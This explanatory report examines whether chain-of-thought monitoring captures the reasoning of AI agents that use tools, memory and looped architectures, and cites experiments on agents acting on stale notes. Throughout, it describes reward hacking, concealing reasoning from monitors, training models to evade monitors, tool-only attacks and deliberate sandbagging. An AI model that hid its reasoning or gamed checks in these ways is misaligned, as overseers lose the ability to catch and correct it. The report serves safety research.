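# Whether chain-of-thought monitoring captures the reasoning of AI agents that use tools and memory

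## How an AI agent works and what a monitor can read

Chain-of-thought monitoring is overseeing AI systems by reading the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text the chain of thought (CoT). The monitor can be a person but is usually a second AI model, which flags errors, rule-breaking or signs of bad intent.

Users first got a CoT by asking a model to "think step by step". Today's reasoning models write one by default because developers train them to reason at length before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training rewards the final answer and does not directly supervise the reasoning. The CoT can therefore contain material that training would remove from the answer, such as an intent to misbehave. The paper cites tests in which models exploiting flaws in a task wrote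 "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

A model's chain of thought is easiest to read when the model answers a single question in one go. But an AI agent has tools, such as a search engine or a command line, and often a memory that outlasts the session. It does part of its problem-solving in programs it runs and in notes it wrote days earlier, and someone reading its current reasoning may see little of either.

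### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model produces text, and the program around it, which engineers call the harness, does the rest. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop is over. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same arrangement and treats it as common to all AI agents. One pass goes like this:

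1. **Prompt.** The harness assembles the text that the model will read: standing instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. **CoT.** The model reads the prompt and writes its reasoning.
3. **Tool call.** The model writes a request in a fixed format, for example to run a piece of code, search the web or edit a file. The model executes nothing itself; the harness passes the request to the right program.
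4. **Tool result.** The harness adds whatever comes back (a web page, an error message, a number) to the record.
5. **Next pass.** The model reads the longer prompt and goes back to reasoning.

The loop stops when the model writes a reply to the user instead of another tool call. OpenAI calls one full run of the loop a turn. If the user writes again, the harness puts the earlier turns, with all their tool calls and outputs, into the next prompt. Some products also keep the earlier reasoning in the prompt, while others remove it.

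Every model has a context window, which limits the total amount of text it can read and write in one call, so the prompt can't grow indefinitely. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* warns that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window. The harness usually handles this through compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary from which the agent continues.

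*Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent technical blog post, reports that compaction leaves Codex with only one summary message and up to 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) of the user's most recent messages. The agent's own earlier replies, the tool results and the contents of files it had read are removed from the context window. When Codex uses OpenAI's own compaction service, the summary is also encrypted, so the agent continues its work from a summary that the person running it cannot read.

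A memory store lasts longer than a context window. It can be a folder of text files, a database, or a vector index, which finds stored passages by similarity of meaning. The agent saves text to it with a tool call. Later, perhaps in a new session, the agent reads the text back with another tool call, or the harness pastes it into the prompt at the start. A new session gets nothing else from the old one's context.

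All of this makes up the agent's outside state, meaning everything its next action depends on except its current CoT and the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and activations (the numbers the model computes as it runs). Even if a model has to write hard reasoning down, as Korbak and colleagues argue, an agent may have done so on an earlier day, in a file rather than in its current CoT.

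### Monitoring and monitorability

A monitor reads some part of an agent's record and flags anything that looks wrong. Developers can then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or investigate further. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment.

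How well monitoring works depends partly on the system being monitored, a quality researchers call monitorability. The current definition comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government. Its *Technical primer* (December 2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as they intend, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence they have.

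The definition is broad, which is useful for agents with memory. It does not single out the CoT, so a file the agent saved last week counts as evidence just as much as a sentence it wrote a second ago. It also covers honest mistakes, which the primer lists first among the things overseers may need to detect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI paper released on the same day as the primer, uses a narrower definition, in which an agent is monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. The narrower definition is easier to test because an experimenter can count the catches, but it fits less well when an agent acts in good faith on a bad note.

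OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) also defines monitorability in a way that can be measured, as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The property may be misconduct, such as deception or reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task), or something harmless, such as whether the agent relied on a particular hint. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent, because a more capable monitor can extract more from the same text and some agents' reasoning is harder to follow. A monitorability score therefore means little without a description of the monitor.

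OpenAI built three kinds of test on this definition:

- An intervention test changes something in the agent's surroundings and asks whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- A process test uses problems with only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance, and asks whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test takes some feature of the result that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether the code cheats, and asks whether the monitor can predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

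The charts report g-mean², which is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of clean cases it lets through. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it lets no clean cases through.

### Why faithfulness is a separate matter

Faithfulness is how closely the written reasoning matches the process that actually produced the answer or action. It differs from monitorability because a monitor usually needs one fact rather than a full account of that process. The words "Let's hack" in a CoT are enough for a monitor looking for cheating, even if the CoT omits nearly everything about how the model found the flaw and why it chose to exploit it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the general point that a CoT can supply useful evidence even when it does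 not faithfully explain how the model reached its answer.

Faithfulness and monitorability also call for different experiments. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures both. In the faithfulness test, a second model sees the first model's answer and CoT for one input, then predicts the first model's answer to a slightly altered input. The more the CoT improves these predictions over those made without it, the more faithful it is. In the monitorability test, the researchers add something to the input that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the CoT has to detect that one influence.

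A monitor can also fail when the CoT is faithful, because the reasoning or the task is too hard for it to judge. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports such a failure on security material, where a panel of language models fell short even though it had the reference answer. The paper does not claim that every monitor would fail there. Human specialists, or monitors with tools for analysing code, might do better. The paper calls for researchers to state which class of monitor they tested, against what baseline, and for which kind of failure.

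Korbak and colleagues accept that the CoT is incomplete but defend monitoring it as one safety layer among several. They warn that a model may do some of its harmful reasoning in its activations and leave the text looking innocent. An incriminating sentence is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a clean CoT is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, at least on tasks the model could do without writing anything down.

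### What the monitor gets to read

Researchers usually compare three scopes:

- A CoT-only monitor reads the reasoning.
- An action-only monitor reads the tool calls, what the tools return and the agent's replies.
- A full-context monitor reads all of these together with the prompt. OpenAI's name for this scope is "all messages".

OpenAI found that monitors generally do much better when they can read an agent's chain of thought than when they see only its actions and final outputs. OpenAI also uses a full-context monitor, an AI reviewer that examines an agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

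A monitor is often just a language model with a carefully written prompt. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for an action-only monitor, taken from the MonitorBench test suite. The monitor receives a question, the correct answer and the agent's proposed solution. It must decide whether the agent openly used the user's guess as a reason for its answer, and it replies with one of two letters. The prompt describes the solution as including the agent's reasoning, which presumably means the explanation in the answer itself, so an action-only monitor can still see the explanation that the agent presents.

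The scope also depends on who is monitoring. A developer can read its own model's full CoT, but a customer often can't. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed vendors' documentation in May 2026, found that OpenAI gives customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of reasoning tokens, but withholds the original text. Anthropic's documentation listed full and summarised displays, but the default for some models, including Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, was to omit the reasoning. When a product summarises or omits the reasoning, a customer's "CoT-only" monitor receives only a summary or an empty field.

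### An invented example: paying supplier B

Suppose a firm uses an agent to handle its invoices. On Monday the agent checks a new supplier. It finds the company in the public register but cannot match the bank account, reasons that the supplier has probably changed banks, and saves the note "supplier B approved" to its memory. On Thursday, in a new session, the agent loads the note, writes and runs a short script to add up the supplier's invoices, and pays them. Thursday's chain of thought contains only the statements that the supplier is approved and that the total is correct.

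The table shows where each piece of the reasoning is and which monitor sees it if all three read the record of Thursday's session.

| Piece of the reasoning | Where it lies | CoT-only | Action-only | Full-context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's CoT, with the doubt about the bank account | Record of Monday's session, if the firm kept it | No | No | No |
| The note, "supplier B approved" | Memory store, then a tool result on Thursday | Only as the CoT repeats it | Yes | Yes |
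| The script that adds up the invoices | Tool call | No | Yes | Yes |
| The script's result | Tool result | Only the claim that the total is correct | Yes | Yes |
| Thursday's CoT | Reasoning text of Thursday's session | Yes | No | Yes |

Thursday's CoT may well be faithful. The agent paid because the note listed the supplier as approved and the script returned a plausible total, and it wrote those reasons down. The monitor can read them but cannot tell that the payment is risky, because the agent left out the doubt on Monday when it shortened its findings to three words.

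A monitor doesn't always need a complete account, either. If the agent had written on Thursday that the note gave no grounds for the approval but that it would pay anyway, a CoT-only monitor could have held the payment, even though the text would still have left out the register search, the bank account and the arithmetic.

A wider scope helps with some of this. A monitor that sees the script can check whether it counts an invoice twice. But what a monitor sees also depends on details of the set-up. If the agent runs a script that it saved last month, Thursday's record may contain only the file's name. If the harness pastes the note into the prompt, the agent never has to fetch it, so an action-only monitor misses it. Even the full-context monitor sees only the current session. A monitor running on Monday could have read the doubt about the bank account, but there was no payment to stop yet.

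For this kind of agent, we therefore need to find out how much of its problem-solving appears in its written reasoning, and what can track the rest.

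## Why hard reasoning tends to be written down, and what tools and memory change

The strongest reason to expect a model's hard reasoning to appear in its CoT is the network's architecture. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which process text through a fixed number of layers. To produce one token, the model runs its input through the layers once, in order (a forward pass). Each layer builds on what earlier layers computed, so a chain of dependent steps within one pass can't be longer than the number of layers.

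Looking back at earlier tokens doesn't remove this limit. While processing token 50, the model can use what it computed for tokens 1 to 49, but each layer can only use results from the layers below it. A result from layer 40 is therefore unavailable to layers 1 to 40 of every later pass. To make it available to those layers, the model has to write it as a token, which the next pass reads as input. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must go through the chain of thought at some point. The chain of thought acts as working memory for intermediate results.

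Suppose a model has to square a number, divide the result by a fixed large number and keep the remainder, then do the same to the remainder, 200 times in all. Nobody knows a general shortcut when the divisor's prime factors are unknown, so each squaring has to wait for the one before. If we generously assume that the model can do one squaring in two layers, a model with 48 layers can do 24 squarings per pass and needs at least nine passes. The ninth pass gives the answer, so the model must write down the intermediate results of the first eight.

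A problem can take many steps without requiring a model to write any of them down. Adding up 200 invoice amounts takes 199 additions, but a network can add the amounts in pairs, then add the pair totals in pairs, and finish in eight rounds. The argument only covers problems whose steps must be done in sequence, and in real tasks it is often hard to tell how many of the steps must be.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this argument precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), for an idealised transformer whose numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of its input. If it answers immediately, it can solve only problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. If it can first write a number of tokens proportional to the input's length, it can simulate any finite-state machine (a device that reads symbols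 one by one and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in), which most theorists believe fixed-depth circuits can't do in general. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Theorems of this kind describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give a number for a particular model. Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah proposed a measure that does, called opaque serial depth, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). It is the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step such as the CoT. For the squaring model, it is 48 layers. This is an upper limit, and a trained model may do far less serial computation between interpretable steps.

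### Necessity and propensity

A model that must write down its reasoning could still use a code that humans can't read. Korbak and colleagues don't expect this by default, because models learn from human text in pretraining and tend to use their CoT much as people use language. They call the combined claim the externalized reasoning property: on hard enough tasks, transformers must use the CoT as working memory, and by default humans can understand it.

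Models also write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues call this propensity and distinguish it from necessity, where the model can't complete the task without a CoT. Training can change propensity. A penalty on long CoTs might teach a model to skip important steps, and a model that learns that someone reads its reasoning might leave certain things out. Necessity should be harder to train away, at least while the architecture stays the same.

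When a monitor catches a model writing about its plan to cheat, it is hard to tell whether the model needed to write the plan down or simply did so. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how many of the successes they list are of each kind. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. A model would probably have to plan ahead and avoid detection to copy its own weights off a company's servers. But as people trust agents with more high-stakes work, some harmful actions will take very little reasoning, as paying the wrong supplier already does.

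### What a code tool and a memory store do to the argument

So far the model has had only its own text to work in. With a code tool, it can write a three-line loop to do the 200 squarings. The harness runs the loop in a Python interpreter, which performs all 200 serial steps, so none of them needs to appear in the CoT. There may be no CoT at all, since most current models can write a loop this simple without reasoning in text first.

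When an agent uses a memory store, the network still does the steps, but they are spread over time. An agent might do 100 squarings on Monday, save the remainder to a file and finish on Thursday. It may have written down everything it needed to, but half of that is in Monday's record. A model can also do the calculation without any CoT. It does 24 squarings in one pass, saves the result with a tool call, reads it back and does 24 more. After nine passes of squaring it has the answer, and the only traces are eight intermediate results in a file.

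OpenAI has seen somewhat similar runs in tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Some successful simulated cyberattacks at the highest reasoning settings consisted only of tool calls, with no CoT tokens, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. It is unclear how much reasoning those attacks took, since each step may have been easy once the previous result was available. A CoT-only monitor would have had nothing to read in these runs, even though every command was visible to an action-only monitor.

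For agents, then, the necessity argument survives in a weaker form. A long serial computation still has to leave the network somewhere, but it can leave through a tool call, a saved file, a summary or a message to another agent as easily as through the CoT. A monitor can rely on the argument only under certain conditions:

- **Every channel carries text or code that the monitor can read.** An encrypted summary, such as the one OpenAI's compaction service produces for Codex, fails this, and so does memory that stores the model's internal vectors.
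- **The harness logs what passed through each channel when it passed.** If the agent overwrites its notes file on Thursday and nobody kept Monday's version, the intermediate results are gone.
- **The monitor gets the logs of all the sessions that contributed.** For the invoice agent, that means Monday's record as well as Thursday's.
- **The tools do no hidden reasoning of their own.** Anyone can rerun a Python loop and inspect each step. If the tool is a second language model and the harness records only its final answer, the serial computation may have happened in a CoT that nobody kept.

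If all of these hold, a full-context monitor of an agent is in roughly the same position as a CoT monitor of a plain model, because the long computation must be somewhere in the material it reads, though the agent's monitor has more material to search.

The other half of the externalized reasoning property, that people can understand what the model wrote, is harder to extend to tools and memory. Pretraining on human text makes a CoT resemble ordinary explanation. It's less clear that it makes a saved variable or a three-word note understandable. The eight numbers in the file are readable, but a monitor can't determine their purpose unless the agent also wrote it down.

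### Necessary reasoning that leaves out the reason

Even a plain model that needs its CoT can leave out what a monitor is looking for. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that known monitoring failures came from tasks where the model didn't need its CoT, and the text rationalised an answer it had already computed. They found that monitors worked when the CoT was necessary. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports failures that rationalisation can't explain.

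They needed tasks that small open models could solve only by reasoning and could hardly guess. They used two medical datasets, in which the model picks one of 10 thyroid conditions or one of 48 other diagnoses, and a third in which it works out an athlete's Olympic sport from details such as height and weight. For one attribute at a time, say the patient's sex, they deleted the sentence that mentioned it and compared how often the model reached the right answer with and without it, sampling up to 2,000 CoTs in each condition. The difference gives a minimum for how often the attribute mattered:

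R = (success rate with the attribute − success rate without it) / success rate with the attribute

If a model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the prompt and 40% without it (invented figures), R is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. This means at least a fifth of the correct answers depended on the patient's sex, so a monitorable CoT should use it in at least a fifth of the correct answers. A second model classified each CoT as either reasoning from the patient's sex or merely repeating it. The monitorability score is the share of CoTs that reasoned from it divided by R, capped at 1. If 2% did, the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1.

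To make sure that the CoT was necessary, Bürger and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately and kept only the cases where its probability of answering correctly was below 1%. In these cases, the CoT can't be a rationalisation of a correct answer the model had already reached.

On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers, and a field in the patient's record about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The CoT almost never used either as a reason, and both scores were close to zero. In the other medical dataset, the CoT also mostly left out sex and age. Failures appeared in all four models tested, the largest of which has 31 billion parameters.

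Bürger and colleagues also tested whether the model used its CoT for other parts of the diagnosis and added the effect of the patient's sex only at the very end. They took CoTs written without the attribute, found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed, inserted the attribute there and forced an answer. This reproduced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have come from shifting the reasoning along the way, without the text mentioning it.

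So the architecture can force a model to write down intermediate results without forcing it to write down everything that shaped them. Bürger and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that a CoT becomes monitorable once the model has to spend many consecutive passes on the matter being monitored. This probably happened in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues. The tasks Bürger and colleagues used were also harmless, and their score only penalises omissions, so a model that listed every attribute as influential would get a perfect score.

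An agent's stored note could easily have the same effect as the patient's sex. Even if the invoice agent has to reason at length about due dates and totals, the words "supplier B approved" in its notes might change the decision without appearing in the reasoning. The experiments can't show how often this happens, since each model answered a single prompt without tools or memory.

### Models that can do more without writing

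The bound on serial steps also depends on the architecture, which developers can change. A looped model (also called a recurrent-depth model) sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the whole stack repeats, the effective depth is the number of layers times the number of loops. Ouro-2.6B, a looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and makes four loops by default, so its effective depth is 192 layers. If only some layers repeat, the effective depth is the number of repeated layers times the number of loops, plus the number of layers that run once.

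For the 200 squarings, still at two layers each, looping has this effect:

| Loops through 48 layers | Effective depth | Squarings per pass | Fewest results the model must write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| 4 | 192 | 96 | 2 |
| 8 | 384 | 192 | 1 |

It is less certain whether monitoring gets worse in practice. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* reports tests of two Ouro models at four, six and eight loops. The prompts contained a cue, such as the user's guess at the answer, and a monitor had to tell from the CoT whether the model had relied on it. When the prompt also told Ouro-1.4B-Thinking to conceal the cue, its monitorability on logic questions fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight. It also fell from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. The CoT-only scores on the other five tasks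 stayed fairly stable.

The models solved about as many problems with more loops as with fewer, so worse performance doesn't explain the drop. But the same researchers found no evidence that looped models were systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Those comparisons are noisy because the models also differ in their training data and methods, and all the models are small. A model can presumably follow a user's guess without any CoT, so the tests are better evidence of whether looped models mention using a cue than of how much hard reasoning has moved out of the text.

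This became a public dispute when Astra came out, because press reports described it as a looped transformer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning (TNW, 2026). His remark concerns no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without writing any reasoning. High scores on competition problems can overstate how much serial reasoning fits into a pass, because many of these problems circulate online with their solutions, and a model may reproduce an answer from its training data instead of working it out.

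The AI critic Gary Marcus went further, warning in *Red Alert* (2026) that the technique behind Astra might make monitoring difficult or impossible. According to TNW, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to the general alarm by saying he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off "a race into unmonitorability". The LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes part of the problem to Astra's greater capability and the rest to other causes, and suggests several possibilities. It also points out that OpenAI relies on CoT monitoring for key evidence that Astra is aligned, so that evidence depends on how much the CoT reveals.

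In November, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), covering pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. It measured two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability (how well a model reasons without a CoT) and CoT controllability (how well it can shape its written reasoning when told to). Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could raise controllability. Pachocki and colleagues expect CoT monitoring to become harder as developers scale models up.

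The finding about pretraining is probably the most uncomfortable because it concerns ordinary progress. The study measures the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model better predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* calls perplexity the company's primary measure of progress and gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If lower perplexity brings more no-CoT capability, a developer can weaken the necessity argument without changing the architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles evidence showing the same correlation and asks every frontier lab to publish its base models' perplexities alongside the length of task they can do without a CoT, as OpenAI has done.

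The November study counts some architectural changes among the things that raise no-CoT capability, which gives some support to the critics' worry about Astra's design. But this evidence doesn't settle what happened with Astra, because a model that can reason silently may still write most of its reasoning down, and the study describes both of its measures as imperfect. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, models with more control over their CoT weren't always better at evading monitors when they tried.

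Developers also have some choice in how much reasoning a model writes down. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with a long CoT sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power to match the stronger one, a noticeable expense for a company that handles millions of requests.

### A safety case for an agent with outside state

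Measurements of no-CoT capability matter most to developers who want to rest a formal safety argument on CoT monitoring. Such an argument is called a safety case, and it sets out step by step why a system will probably not bring about a catastrophe. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes one in two parts:

1. Without its CoT, the model lacks the dangerous capability in question.
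2. If the CoT gives the model that capability, a monitor will detect the dangerous reasoning in it.

Monitoring doesn't require a fully faithful CoT. The model may reason silently about harmless things, as long as it can't do the reasoning needed to cause a catastrophe without the monitor detecting it.

The first part calls for testing dangerous capabilities with the CoT switched off. Schulz explains that such a test overestimates the no-CoT capability if the model uses its reply to the user as a scratchpad, and underestimates it if the testers fail to get the model's best performance. Some models, for example, do better when they can first write meaningless filler tokens, since the extra positions allow more parallel computation. A model might also underperform on purpose.

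For the second part, testers try to help the model evade the monitor. They explain the monitoring set-up to it, suggest ways to hide its reasoning, give it an unmonitored scratch space and finally train it against the monitor. Emmons and colleagues did all this, and with enough training their model evaded the monitor completely. Schulz argues that if any prompt enables a model to evade the monitor, a developer can't rely on monitoring during wide deployment, because the model will eventually encounter such a text.

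Tools and memory complicate both parts. If testers switch off the CoT and the tools together, they learn what the network can do alone. But a deployed agent that writes no CoT still has its code tool and files, and it can use them for serial computation, as in the squaring example. Testers should therefore remove only the CoT and leave everything else in place, including a memory store with realistic contents. An agent that passes the test with an empty store might fail it when its notes contain a detailed plan from last week.

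The monitoring claim also has to cover tool calls, results, files and summaries, and the developer has to show that no unlogged channel exists. A memory store that the monitor doesn't read is much like the unmonitored scratch space that Emmons and colleagues gave their model to help it evade detection. Memory also persists between sessions. If the agent saves a web page that describes how to disguise reasoning, the text will be there in later sessions, and a monitor that reads only those sessions may miss its source.

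A developer could instead reduce the outside state, for instance by wiping the store after every task or allowing only short programs. That would make both claims easier to defend, but it would also remove much of what lets an agent work on something for a week, and the firm presumably wanted an agent for that ability.

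## Do agents act on their current reasoning or on earlier notes?

After an agent has worked for a while, its context window usually contains some of its own earlier notes. Its next action may depend on those notes, on the reasoning it writes just before acting, or on both. The difference matters for monitoring because the notes and the reasoning can conflict.

To find out which reasoning an agent acts on, researchers have to remove or change part of the text and see whether the agent acts differently. Reading the record isn't enough, because a sentence can appear in the CoT without affecting the action. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran this test separately on current and earlier reasoning in *Computation, Not Memory*.

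### A task with changing locks

The agent operates a small file system with three log files and a report. Each file is locked or unlocked and sits in a logs folder or an archive. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

The first message lists each file as locked or unlocked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. If beta.log started locked and the job has flipped it once, it is now unlocked, but the agent has to work that out or spend a turn checking. The prompt always contains every announcement and all the agent's own commands, so the agent always has the information it needs.

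Mouseli and Moayedi used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Both can either reason first or answer directly, so the researchers could switch reasoning off without changing the weights. Separately, they varied how much of the agent's earlier replies stayed in the prompt:

- only the commands
- the commands and the notes, meaning the visible text of each reply, which often includes a remark such as "beta.log is unlocked"
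- everything, including the full earlier reasoning

They measured how often the agent broke the rule about locked files:

V = lock-violating commands / eligible attempts

An eligible attempt is a command to move or delete a file that is still in the logs folder. It violates the rule if the file is locked. Two differences then separate generating reasoning from retaining it:

Effect of generating = V(no reasoning, commands only) − V(reasoning, commands only)

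Effect of retaining = V(reasoning, commands only) − V(reasoning, everything kept)

The table gives the violation rates, including those from a longer version of the task with sixteen turns and seven flips.

| Reasons before acting? | Kept from earlier replies | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
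| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

For Qwen3-8B in the eight-turn task, generating reasoning lowers the violation rate from 22.8% to 1.9%. Retaining that reasoning lowers the rate by another 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Qwen3.5-9B shows the same pattern, but less clearly. Qwen3-8B also completed the task in about three quarters of episodes when it reasoned and 44% when it didn't, so the drop in violations wasn't simply due to caution.

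In the sixteen-turn task, keeping everything cut the violation rate by nearly three percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1), even though the agent was also reasoning at each turn. Keeping only the notes made no difference.

Keeping the full history in the prompt also helps an agent that doesn't reason before acting. Mouseli and Moayedi had each model choose commands without reasoning for 400 saved decisions. With only the earlier commands in the prompt, Qwen3-8B made 5.25 violations per 100 decisions and Qwen3.5-9B made 9.75. With the full history, both made 1.25. But part of this improvement came from doing less. Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files with the full history and no current reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned and had only its earlier commands.

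### When a correct note goes out of date

To see what happens when the situation changes after an agent writes a note, Mouseli and Moayedi picked 150 points per model at which the agent had correctly noted whether a log file was locked. The file was locked at half of these points and unlocked at the other half. They continued each history twice, once with a new announcement that the job had changed whether that file was locked and once without.

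The table shows how often the agent moved the file in the 75 cases where the note was "unlocked". In these cases the flip locked the file, so moving it was a violation. The notes stayed in the prompt throughout.

| Model | Reasons before acting? | Moves without the flip | Moves after the flip | Update sensitivity, all 150 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 36 | 31 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 52 | 21 | 0.33 |
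| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 33 | 17 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 40 | 1 | 0.31 |

Update sensitivity is the change in how often the agent moves the file after the file becomes locked or unlocked. The change is positive if the agent moves a newly locked file less often or a newly unlocked file more often. An agent that always adjusted would score 1. Qwen3-8B with reasoning scores (52 − 21) / 75 = 0.41 when the flip locks the file and (19 − 0) / 75 = 0.25 when it unlocks the file, for an average of 0.33.

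Without current reasoning, both agents mostly continued as if nothing had changed. The stale note made Qwen3-8B do worse. The agent moved the newly locked file 31 times with its notes in the prompt, but only 10 times without them.

The agents responded to their current reasoning, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of 75 cases. One of the researchers read all 21 chains of thought. In each, the model concluded that the file was unlocked, and the job had toggled the same file earlier in the history. In 11 of them, the model wrote that the file had been toggled "again" but still got the answer wrong. When the researchers numbered the announcements so that the model could tell them apart, errors fell from 26 to 13 in a fresh run. Qwen3.5-9B was more careful and checked the file before doing anything else in 36 of 75 cases.

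A CoT-only monitor would have trouble catching these 21 errors. The reasoning accurately predicts the agent's next command, but it reads like an argument for a permitted move. Only a monitor that also has the announcements and counts them correctly can tell that the move breaks the rule.

### Does the action follow the text?

Reasoning could help simply by giving the model more tokens to compute with, regardless of their content. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and put different text before the command. The rates below come from single decisions in the middle of an episode, so they can't be compared with the rates for whole episodes.

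| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B, violations per attempt | Qwen3.5-9B, violations per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the model's reasoning has tokens | 47% | 40% |
| Reasoning the model wrote in a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own reasoning for this prompt | 6% | 4% |

With the accurate table, Qwen3-8B's violations rose from 21 to 32, even though the table gave it the answer it would otherwise have had to work out. The agent largely stopped checking files and tried to move more of them, including files that the table listed as locked. Its violation rate per attempt fell only because attempts rose from 43 to 101. The reasoning seems both to work out which files are locked and to connect that to what the agent is allowed to do.

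The swap test gives stronger evidence that the action depends on the content of the reasoning. The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, and had each model reason about both. They then gave the model the locked history with the reasoning it had written for the unlocked one. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. It never moved the file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked history, and it moved the file in 45 pairs when the file was unlocked. For Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding figures were 41, 0 and 41 of 104 pairs.

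When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs. Swapping the CoT should have made little difference if the model had already chosen its action from the history and the CoT only described that choice, because the correct history was still in the prompt.

They repeated the swap with files that the job had flipped once. Qwen3-8B again followed the reasoning it was given, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the swapped reasoning and in 4 with its own. Qwen3.5-9B didn't clearly show this effect. Its own reasoning made it cautious about these files whether or not they were locked, so a swap could change little.

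Changing only the sentences about the lock, such as from "locked" to "unlocked", had almost no effect on the move. One edited CoT for Qwen3.5-9B contained the line "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the model didn't touch the file. The action appears to follow the plan in the text more than the individual facts, so a monitor that only checks the facts could miss what the agent is about to do.

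### What the agent can report without reasoning

Instead of reading the CoT, a monitor could try asking the model directly about the current situation. Mouseli and Moayedi did this by adding the question "Is this file currently locked?" to the prompt and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen locked file gets a higher "locked" score than a randomly chosen unlocked one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect readout and 0.5 for guessing.

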